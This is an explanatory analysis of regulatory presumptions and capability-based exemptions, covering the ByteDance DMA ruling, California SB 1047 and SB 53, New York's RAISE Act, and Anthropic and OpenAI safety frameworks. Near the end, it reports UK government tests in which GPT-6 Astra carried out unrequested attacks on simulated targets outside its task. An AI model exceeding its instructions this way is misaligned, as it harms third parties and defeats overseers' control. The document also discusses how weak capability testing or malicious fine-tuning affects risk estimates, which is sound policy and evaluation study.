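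*Impact on the EU market.* ByteDance's EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, and the company argued that most of its market value came from China. According to Mondaq's *First DMA Ruling*, ByteDance was the only gatekeeper that met the market-value test but not the turnover test. The court replied that ByteDance could use money from China to strengthen its position in Europe. ByteDance had to prove that any cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this, and the Commission did not have to investigate them itself.

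*Use of rival networks.* ByteDance argued that TikTok did not lock in its users, because about 82% of them also used Instagram and 77% also used Facebook. But on every network in its data, more than 65% of users also used two others. If that were enough for a rebuttal, almost no social network could be a gateway. The figures also did not show how much time people spent on each network.

ByteDance argued that, unlike Meta and Alphabet, it had no ecosystem of connected services to reinforce its platform. The court found that ByteDance had asserted this without describing how its services in the EU related to one another. The court accepted that a company cannot be required to take "excessive or unrealistic steps" to rebut a presumption, but held that ByteDance was in the best position to describe its own services. In any case, TikTok had grown to half the size of Facebook and of Instagram without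 an ecosystem like Meta's.

*Low advertising activity.* The figures for business users covered only those registered with TikTok, which had introduced registration in 2022 in a limited number of member states. They left out businesses that reached customers by posting videos or paying influencers. The court found the sample too unrepresentative to show how important TikTok was to businesses in general.

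ByteDance said that Meta's Reels and Alphabet's Shorts had copied TikTok and that many users had left TikTok. The court observed that even more users had joined. It added that the DMA aims above all to let companies that are not gatekeepers compete, so a challenge from two other gatekeepers didn't show that TikTok's position was open to competition.

The Commission won despite making errors. It had wrongly dismissed the low turnover and the advertising evidence as irrelevant, and it had claimed that ByteDance had an ecosystem without first giving the company a chance to respond. The court held that these errors could not have changed the outcome because the Commission's other reasons were sufficient.

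### Evidence that came too late

In court, ByteDance argued for the first time that TikTok's users made up only 5–10% of the combined users of nine platforms, including YouTube, LinkedIn and Reddit. The court refused to consider this comparison because ByteDance had not put it to the Commission. A company can raise new arguments in court only to answer a point in the decision on which it had no chance to comment.

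The court applied the filing rule strictly. ByteDance's notification included some data on its competitors, but only in its arguments on a different presumption, so the court would not consider the data as evidence that TikTok's position was not entrenched.

The court also thought the comparison was wrong because some of the platforms were not social networks. The comparison must also have counted the same people once for each platform they used, because if 125 million is 5–10% of the total, the total is between 1.25 and 2.5 billion, several times the population of the EU. Counting this way makes every platform look small. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a commentary on the appeal, takes its title from this problem.

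ByteDance pointed to Microsoft's successful rebuttals for Bing and Edge, but Microsoft had filed much better data. They showed that Bing had 3.6% of search-engine activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search, while Edge had 5.8% of browser activity and was ten times smaller than Chrome. TikTok was half the size of its largest rivals.

### The appeal

ByteDance appealed to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, in September 2024. At the hearing in May 2026, it argued that it had only to "call into question" its gatekeeper status, not disprove it (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). It also argued that the presumptions now catch fast-growing challengers as well as established large platforms. According to Courthouse News, the Commission replied that TikTok's rapid growth was a reason to apply the law, because the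 law is meant to stop platforms before they become untouchable.

On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, recommended that it dismiss the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi also settled on a standard of a "high degree of plausibility". Schrepel places this between the mere doubts that ByteDance argued should be enough and the near-certainty that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" seemed to require. The opinion isn't binding and covers only part of the appeal. The Straits Times reported that judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases and that it expected a ruling within months.

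The ruling will probably matter for AI developers because the Commission's guidelines use the same test. If the court accepted that doubts were enough, conflicting test results such as METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol might support a rebuttal.

If the court keeps the present standard, a developer could still argue that the guidelines require more than the AI Act does. The General Court's reasoning gives that argument some support, because it derived the high standard from "exceptionally" and "manifestly" together, and the AI Act uses only "exceptionally".

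Neither the General Court nor Biondi seems to have attached a probability to "a high degree of plausibility", so it is hard to say how good a capability test must be to meet it. In the earlier example of detection rates, the chance that a model with a low score lacked the capability was about 83% on the better test, which might be enough, and about 62% on the weaker test, which probably would not be. But a developer usually can't say which kind of test it has run.

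### What carries over to AI models

Training compute resembles the figures in the DMA, since companies can work out both from their own records. The evidence for a rebuttal differs more. ByteDance and the Commission agreed that TikTok had 125 million users but disagreed about what that showed. ByteDance already had most of the evidence it failed to file, such as how its services were connected, or could have collected it in the ordinary course of business. Benchmark scores, by contrast, exist only once someone runs the test, and they depend on how much effort the tester makes.

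User numbers can also depend on how users are counted. The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a dispute under the DSA, which, like the DMA, has a threshold of 45 million monthly users. Technius, the company behind the adult site Stripchat, reported about 31 million. It had removed duplicate visitors and then deducted another 49% for people who left after viewing one page. The Commission thought the count of unique visitors already excluded such people, and used a figure of about 62 million. Technius later recalculated the number as about 37 million. The General Court held that the Commission could reject the 49% deduction if it gave sufficient reasons, and did not have to work out a better one for the company.

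The choice of method therefore determined which side of the threshold Stripchat fell on, much as the choice of harness can for a test score. But a disagreement about users is easier to resolve, because anyone with the visitor records can repeat the calculation with and without the 49% deduction. That deduction accounts for nearly all of the difference between the first two figures, since 51% of 62 million is about 32 million. The records of a weak capability test don't show how the model would have answered with better tools, so the regulator has to run the test again.

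Some lessons from the DMA do carry over:

- The company has to supply the analysis. A developer that files a thin test can't expect the Commission to do a better one on its behalf, just as the Commission didn't have to investigate ByteDance's barriers in Europe or correct Technius's deduction.
- The evidence must represent what the law is concerned with. Figures for registered advertisers didn't describe TikTok's business users, and scores from a plain harness don't describe a model that customers will use with a full one.
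- The comparison must use the right group. A developer could make its model look weak by comparing it with specialised systems or by choosing tests on which it does badly.
- A large gap is much easier to defend than a moderate one. Llama 3.1 405B is more like Bing, while Dunlin, the invented model that was 17 points behind the leader, is closer to TikTok.
- The effort required must be realistic. A developer is in the best position to test its own model, as ByteDance was to describe its own services, but not to test a competitor's.

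The comparison with AI regulation has two limits. Bing was 25 times smaller than Google Search on a scale where that ratio has a clear meaning, but a model that scores 40% on a test isn't half as capable as one that scores 80%, so courts and regulators can't read the size of a capability gap directly from the scores. And if a developer can't test its competitors' models properly, the Commission has to do part of the comparison that Microsoft did itself for Bing and Google.

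The rule against late evidence would be harsher for AI developers. ByteDance's service had been running in the EU for almost five years when it notified the Commission, but an AI developer may have to file before its model exists. If the Commission rejected a rebuttal based on forecasts, a court applying the rule strictly might not let the developer challenge that decision with tests of the finished model. The safest course would be to send the test results to the Commission before it decides. A court might be more flexible, though, because the General Court justified the rule partly by the need to designate gatekeepers quickly, and the AI Act sets no deadline for deciding on a rebuttal.

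Companies also have less to gain from filing a rebuttal under the AI Act. Under the DMA, a company that persuades the Commission to open a market investigation is free of the duties for that service until the investigation ends, and a newly designated gatekeeper has six months to comply. The AI Act gives developers no such delay. This removes an incentive to file weak arguments just to gain time, but a successful rebuttal may come after the developer has done most of the compliance work.

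Court review is unlikely to fix this in time. The General Court refused to suspend ByteDance's duties in February 2024 and took eight months to rule, even under an expedited procedure. The appeal was still undecided in October 2026, more than three years after the designation. The ruling will still matter to ByteDance because TikTok remains one of Europe's largest social networks. But a developer that had started a similar case at the same time over GPT-4, the most capable model available when the Commission designated TikTok, would now be waiting for a ruling on a model that newer ones have long since overtaken.

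## California's exemption by testing and the fixed thresholds that replaced it

Under the EU AI Act, a developer's duties end only when the Commission accepts its rebuttal. In 2024, early versions of California's Senate Bill 1047 would have let developers exempt models they judged safe enough, with penalties for careless judgments. Legislators removed this exemption that June, and the laws California and New York have passed since do not let developers avoid a compute threshold by testing their models.

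### A threshold that could fall, then one that could rise

Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of "covered models" to protect them from theft, be able to shut them down, and write and follow a safety protocol. Under the 8 April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was covered if it met either of two conditions:

- its training took more than 10^26 operations, or
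- its training took enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by common benchmarks.

The second condition resembled a threshold in effective compute, so it would have covered smaller training runs as algorithms improved. If the compute needed to match a 2024 model halved every eight months, a run of about 1.25 × 10^25 operations would have met the condition two years later.

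This rule accounted for algorithmic progress, but it would have been hard to apply because the reference model did not exist. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) reported that they knew of no model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the end of 2024. A developer would have had to estimate a hypothetical model's score and compare its own model with that estimate.

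The California Legislature's text of 5 June dropped the second condition and added to the first a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million. At $1 per 10^18 operations, exactly 10^26 operations would cost that much. If the price later halved, a model would need more than 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered. The earlier threshold would have fallen as algorithms improved, while the new one would rise as computing got cheaper.

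### The limited duty exemption

The 8 April text required a developer to determine, before training, whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Later that month, a revised draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) made this determination optional and called the result a "limited duty exemption". The June text lowered the standard to "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty.

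A capability was hazardous if it would make certain disasters significantly easier to cause. These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. This was an absolute standard, unlike the EU's comparison with the most advanced models.

The June text gave developers two ways to qualify for the exemption. Before training, a developer could determine that its model would be no more generally capable than either a model outside the law that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities or another exempt model. The second comparison could have spread mistakes, because if weak testing had led one developer to exempt a dangerous model, others could have relied on that model to exempt their own.

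After training, a developer without an exemption had to test its model and could qualify on the results. Its safety protocol had to name in advance the tests and results that would be good enough, in sufficient detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to explain how the tests allowed for:

- fine-tuning and other changes by outside experts trying to bring out the dangerous ability,
- later modifications, such as adding tools or removing safeguards, and
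- a reasonable margin for safety.

This is a much more specific standard for elicitation than the EU sets for rebuttals. It also treats safeguards as the European Commission does, since a filter that someone could remove would not count in the model's favour.

The developer would decide whether its model was exempt, then certify its reasons under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office. If it had tested a finished model, it would also have to submit its methods and results no later than 30 days after release. The Division would review the certifications once a year, publish summaries and advise the Attorney General, but the bill gave it no power to approve or reject an exemption.

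The main control was the possibility of a lawsuit. An exemption was "unreasonable", and left all the developer's duties in place, if the developer reached the wrong answer by ignoring a foreseeable risk or weakness in its tests. A weakness was foreseeable if, by the time of release, another developer of a comparable model or a recognised standards or testing body had identified it. Developers would therefore have had to improve their testing as knowledge advanced. But the text did not require other developers to have published what they knew, so a company's exemption could have been unreasonable because of a flaw that a rival had found privately.

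For violations from 2026 onward, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer that mistakenly exempted a model in good faith before training could avoid liability by reporting the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and not operating the model until the developer complied with the other duties. Perjury normally requires a knowingly false statement, so a mistaken but sincere certificate would not have been perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) listed the meaning of perjury among the points that opponents had misrepresented.

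The text did not specify who would have to prove in court that an exemption was unreasonable. In a civil action, the plaintiff normally bears that burden, and here the plaintiff would have been the Attorney General. If that rule applied, the developer had to produce evidence for the exemption, but the state would have borne the burden of persuasion when challenging it.

### Why legislators removed it

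*SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed removing the exemption and gave two reasons.

The first was that the bill asked developers to assess a model before it existed. The committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, which called this a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to train a model to test it but could not train it until it had shown that the model qualified. That was wrong about the June text, which made the exemption optional. A developer without one could still train its model if it met the other duties, then test it and qualify afterwards. The Chamber's criticism of the evidence available before training was stronger, since that evidence could be little more than a forecast.

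Second, the committee reasoned that exempting some models above the threshold made little sense because the bill treated them all as inherently risky. But the committee conceded in the same analysis that models trained with 10^26 operations might "end up being completely harmless". It preferred to address this by letting the Frontier Model Division revise the compute thresholds from 2027. That would exempt a whole class of models once the evidence showed they were safe, but not an individual model that was weak for its training compute.

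Supporters of the bill had relied on the exemption to answer critics. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on a website promoting the bill, said that developers could release covered models openly if they tested them and reasonably determined that the models lacked highly hazardous capabilities. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticized the exemption's removal for making the bill more costly without improving safety. This is true for harmless models, but whether it is true overall depends on how many dangerous models would have received exemptions after poor testing.

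The committee's version kept the testing but dropped the rebuttable presumption. Before using or releasing a covered model, a developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. A low score could reduce the safeguards a model needed but could no longer exempt it from the law.

### The veto

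The California Legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He asked whether the law should depend on a model's cost and compute or on its "actual risks regardless of these factors". He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so it could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings or for critical decisions.

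The exemption would have excused large models that tests showed to be harmless, so removing it contributed to his second objection. Keeping it would not have fully satisfied him, because he wanted the rules to depend on how people used a model as well as on what it could do. The comparable-performance condition would have partly met his first objection by covering some models below 10^26 operations, but it would have missed specialised ones such as the drug-discovery tool MegaSyn, which would do badly on general benchmarks.

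Newsom did not propose a different test for which models the bill should cover. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. If that is a fair summary, covering a few harmless models would have put little burden on their developers, although the bill also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

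### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Exactly a year after the veto, California enacted a law with the same compute threshold and lighter duties. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its developer must publish a short report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

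Developers cannot exempt a model from SB 53 by testing it. Large developers must describe how they test for dangerous capabilities, but they decide which results count as dangerous, and a low score affects what they report and do under their own frameworks. The framework duty depends on a developer's revenue as well as the compute threshold, so it covers a large company with a mediocre model above the threshold but not a start-up with little revenue that trained one of the world's most capable models.

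New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now resembles SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended act copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. The act no longer requires an annual outside audit or bans the release of models that create an unreasonable risk. Its maximum penalty for repeat violations is $3 million, which is higher than California's.

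The amendments also narrowed the act's reach over smaller models derived from larger ones. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs to give it similar abilities. The New York State Senate's bill covered any model distilled from a frontier model. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the version that Hochul signed in December covered distilled models only if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. The amendments removed distillation from the definition.

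Suppose a large developer spends $8 million and 8 × 10^24 operations distilling a small model from a frontier model. The December version would have covered the small model. The amended act and SB 53 probably would not, because they count the compute for a model's original training run and later modifications, and a distilled model is usually a new model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this kind of reuse can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, and recommend that regulators account for it when they count compute.

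A fine-tuned copy of a frontier model stays above the threshold because the count includes compute from the original training run. But SB 53 applies to a developer only if it used, or intended to use, that much compute itself, so a small company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars does not become a frontier developer.

Neither state has an automatic way to update the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change SB 53's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. A late version of SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027. In New York, the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, but changing a number written into the statute would probably still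 require legislation.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree, which the government can amend more quickly than a statute. The decree sets it at 10^26 operations. It also appears to require that a system use the most advanced technology and pose a serious, widespread risk. If so, the law covers only systems that meet both the compute threshold and these other criteria, and a developer could use poor test results to argue that its system is not advanced enough.

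### One weak model under each law

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model called Curlew with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, spending $150 million on compute. The company uses outdated methods, and Curlew scores 22 out of 100 on a hacking test. Under the company's protocol, a score of 50 indicates a hazardous capability and the safety margin is 10 points, so Curlew must score 40 or lower.

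Under the June 2024 text of SB 1047, outside experts would also have to try to improve the score. They fine-tune Curlew, give it tools and reach 31. The company certifies an exemption, which frees it from most of the bill's duties for Curlew. But suppose a rival had already found that a better harness adds 15 points to similar models. With that harness, Curlew would score 46, which is inside the margin. If the company had ignored that finding, its exemption would be unreasonable, its duties would remain, and it could face a penalty of up to $15 million.

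| Law | Is Curlew covered? | Effect of its low score |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 text | Until the company certifies an exemption | Can end most duties |
| SB 1047 after the committee's amendments | Yes | May reduce the safeguards needed |
| SB 53 | Yes | Changes what the company reports, not whether it must report |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Yes | As under SB 53 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Perhaps not | May show that Curlew is not among the most advanced systems |

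In the EU, Curlew's training compute would be far above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and the company would have to convince the Commission that the model was clearly behind the best ones.

### What a conclusive rule gains and loses

Under SB 53, Curlew's developer knows before training that the law will apply, and nobody has to decide whether a score of 31 or 46 is the right one. The law says the Department of Technology's recommendations must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered, how simple the determination is and whether outsiders can verify it. Capability tests do poorly on all three. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* accepts that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but points out that developers often discover them only after training or even after release.

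A conclusive rule also gives developers no reason to try to avoid regulation by testing badly. When a company can be exempted based on its own tests, the one with the weakest tests has the best chance of an exemption, unless someone catches it.

Fixed thresholds are less accurate, since Curlew's developer must comply even if its model is harmless. An exemption could correct that error, but it would not catch a capable model below the threshold.

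The exemption's value depends on how good the tests are. Suppose ten models exceed the threshold, two of them are dangerous, and complying costs $1 million per model. Suppose also that the tests detect a dangerous model 80% of the time and never flag a harmless one. The exemption would then cover the eight harmless models and, on average, 0.4 of a dangerous one, saving $8.4 million. It would be worthwhile only if the duties would have prevented less than $21 million of expected harm per dangerous model exempted. If the detection rate were 40%, the exemption would cover 1.2 dangerous models on average and save $9.2 million, and the break-even figure would fall to about $7.7 million.

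Compliance probably costs much less under SB 53 than it would have under SB 1047, which makes it easier to justify covering harmless models. If complying cost $20 million per model, the two break-even figures would rise to $420 million and about $153 million, strengthening the case for an exemption. But stricter duties should also prevent more harm, so wrongly exempting a dangerous model because of a poor test would leave more harm unprevented.

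## Company safety frameworks that assume a capability until tests rule it out

Several AI companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied stronger safeguards to a model because their tests could not rule out a dangerous capability. This resembles a rebuttable presumption, except that the company itself decides whether the evidence is good enough.

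### Testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms. Anthropic's models were at ASL-2 at the time. ASL-3 added stronger protection against theft and misuse for models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe or could begin to copy themselves without human help.

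Anthropic (2023) promised to test for ASL-3 abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It estimated effective compute from performance, such as the drop in a model's prediction error. The metric suits this purpose because Anthropic only has to compare its own models with one another.

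The warning tests were meant to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the danger line is 600 units, the tests trigger at 100. A model at 99 passes, and the next compute-based test comes at 396, which sets off the warning while the model is still a third below the danger line. But if weak testing had measured a model at 99 when its true strength was 160, the next compute-based test would come at 640, after the model had crossed the line. The buffer could therefore cover an underestimate of about 1.5 times, much less than the five- to 20-fold gains that Heim and Koessler cited for improvements after pre-training.

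Anthropic allowed for some of those gains separately by counting a model as ASL-3 if further training, tools or prompting could give it the dangerous abilities for less than 1% of its training cost. Anthropic noted that training a model to refuse dangerous requests would rarely keep it below ASL-3, because someone could almost certainly undo that training for less than that. If Anthropic found that its tests had not brought out the full abilities of a model already on sale, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

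Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold trigger but measured the increase from the last fully assessed model. The other trigger became six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, because Anthropic found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods. A model that met neither trigger needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, asked for it.

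The two triggers would occur about equally often. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the compute used for leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year and better algorithms added a further 2.8-fold, or about 12-fold combined. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes just under seven months.

The 2024 version also dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% allowance. Anthropic said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer it needed.

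### What Anthropic had to show

In 2023 a model moved to stronger safeguards if it passed a warning test. The 2024 version put the burden the other way round, requiring Anthropic's staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each danger threshold. The case had four parts:

- a map of the most likely and most harmful ways to misuse the model,
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, with an explanation of why it failed them,
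- proof that researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker could not get sufficiently useful help from it, and
- an informal forecast of how much results would improve before the next full assessment.

For elicitation, Anthropic assumed that an attacker might steal the model or get around its safeguards. Its staff therefore had to test versions without safety training and consider what an attacker could gain from better tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

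The case also had to hold for some time after the tests. Anthropic had to conclude that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in techniques available to a moderately resourced group. This requirement replaced the 1% allowance with a judgement, and Anthropic admitted that estimating these future gains was very difficult.

If the staff could not make the case, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, then shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Anthropic expected that it might be unable to rule out a risk for a substantial period even though its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold, and this happened within a year.

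### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not determined that the model needed them. The relevant threshold was whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's own tests focused on biological weapons.

The system card, a report that Anthropic published with the model, describes a controlled trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

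| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic regarded a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, and every participant made critical errors, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule the capability out. That caution was reasonable because the groups were so small. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9, and in a group of ten, one participant scoring 30 points lower would have reduced the average by that much.

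Anthropic also gave its models two long virology tasks. It treated scores below 50% as ruling out the capability and scores above 80% as evidence that the model had it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists found that the model substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

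The trial measured written plans, so it did not show how much the model would help someone in a laboratory. Anthropic said it did not know how the result would translate to the real world. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, also questioned the scale. Five times a score of 25% is 125%, so no group could have reached the upper, fivefold figure if scores stopped at 100%, and Anthropic had not published the grading rubric. They still thought the decision was largely justified, because the evidence was too weak to establish the risk or rule it out.

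Anthropic's rule required its staff to prove that Opus 4 was not dangerous, so a ratio of 2.53 led to ASL-3. Under a rule that required proof of danger, the same ratio would probably have kept the model at ASL-2.

Anthropic also ruled the capability out for Sonnet 4, the smaller model released at the same time, although some of the evidence was inconclusive. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, in the middle range that required further evaluation, and the trial used an earlier version that was probably less capable. Anthropic based its decision on Deloitte's finding that the model was similar to the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, and on other results that were well below those of Opus 4. It also found that the finished models did better on one virology task than the versions it had tested without safeguards, so removing a model's refusals is not always enough to bring out its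 full ability.

Anthropic's preparation had made the decision on Opus 4 easier. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 to put stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it hadn't yet shown they were necessary. The main addition was a set of classifiers, models that monitor requests and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic expected them to need only moderate extra computing power. The case shows that a company may accept the presumption when the safeguards are ready and add little burden, but not what it would do if the presumption delayed a release by six months.

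Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* left open removing the safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The company does not appear to have published a final answer on whether it was. On the page of its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, Anthropic later described the decision to activate the safeguards as precautionary again.

### Three decisions at OpenAI

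OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats, a threshold close to Anthropic's for ASL-3.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use software to complete tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry. The company called this a precaution in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had prepared in advance, and a month earlier it had warned that it expected its coming models to reach this level.

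The decision left the system's actual ability unsettled, and OpenAI's published tests of earlier models suggest why. Ho and Berg found that about half of OpenAI's biological evaluations were automatically graded question sets. They argue that a low score is reassuring, but a high score doesn't show whether a model has the capability, because the questions leave out much of the difficulty of real laboratory work.

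GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. That level covers models that could remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had trained the model directly to find software vulnerabilities, so it had reason to expect some of the necessary skills. But finding a vulnerability is only one step in an attack, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from beginning to end. It again described the classification as a precaution.

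OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, announcing on 7 August 2026, before the model's release, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. The presumption therefore affected OpenAI's own work before anyone outside the company could use the model.

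On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level. It began releasing the model two days later but limited access to its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Under the 2025 framework, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The other three decisions left open whether the model had the capability, but with Astra, OpenAI went in less than four weeks from taking a precaution to finding that the model had it.

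Some outside evidence came later from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task, through software the targets relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. The result is evidence of both skill and a tendency to exceed instructions, but a simulation cannot establish how Astra would do against well-defended real systems. It also provides little evidence about whether OpenAI's filters are good enough, since they were off during the test.

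### OpenAI's attempt to show that a capability was absent

A precautionary classification works only if the company can keep safeguards on the model. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two language models that anyone could download and modify. OpenAI would have no control over how people used them, so filters on its own servers would not have helped if it had been unable to rule out the High level. It therefore tried to find out how dangerous someone could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

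Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They used "malicious fine-tuning", further training meant to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. They then tested the modified versions alongside OpenAI's closed models and other companies' downloadable ones.

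In both fields, the modified gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below the High level. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other downloadable models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached High even after this training, and the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of the changes they recommended to the training and tests.

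This is much stronger evidence than a low score on an ordinary test, because the team was trying to raise the score and had OpenAI's own training methods. Few attackers could have matched that effort at the time. But the study had three weaknesses as proof that the model lacked the capability.

New ways to improve a model may appear after its release. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic asked its staff to allow for improvements made before the next assessment, a matter of months, but people can keep improving a downloaded model indefinitely. Outside reviewers who check a testing method for missing steps still cannot rule out techniques that nobody has invented yet.

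The conclusion also depends on o3 having been below the High level, a judgement OpenAI made itself. Ho and Berg counted four biological evaluations in the system card for o3 and its smaller relative, o4-mini, compared with ten for Claude Opus 4. They considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, for which Anthropic could not rule out a very similar threshold. The companies may have reached different conclusions because their models had different biological skills or because one company demanded more evidence. Outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right because nobody had run both companies' models through the same unpublished tests.

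Comparing a model with other downloadable models measures the additional risk of one more release, not the total risk. In 2023 Anthropic ruled out this comparison for its own policy. It would compare its models' danger with that of tools such as search engines, but not with that of other companies' language models, because otherwise each company could use its competitors' dangerous models to justify releasing its own.

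### When the developer can change the rule

Anthropic gave up much of its earlier approach in February 2026, when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as version 3.0. The new version mentions the fourfold trigger only in its record of past changes.

| | 2023 version | 2024 version | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic reassesses risk | Every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | After a fourfold rise since the last full assessment, or six months of better elicitation | Risk Report every three to six months, and a discussion of any "significantly more capable" public release |
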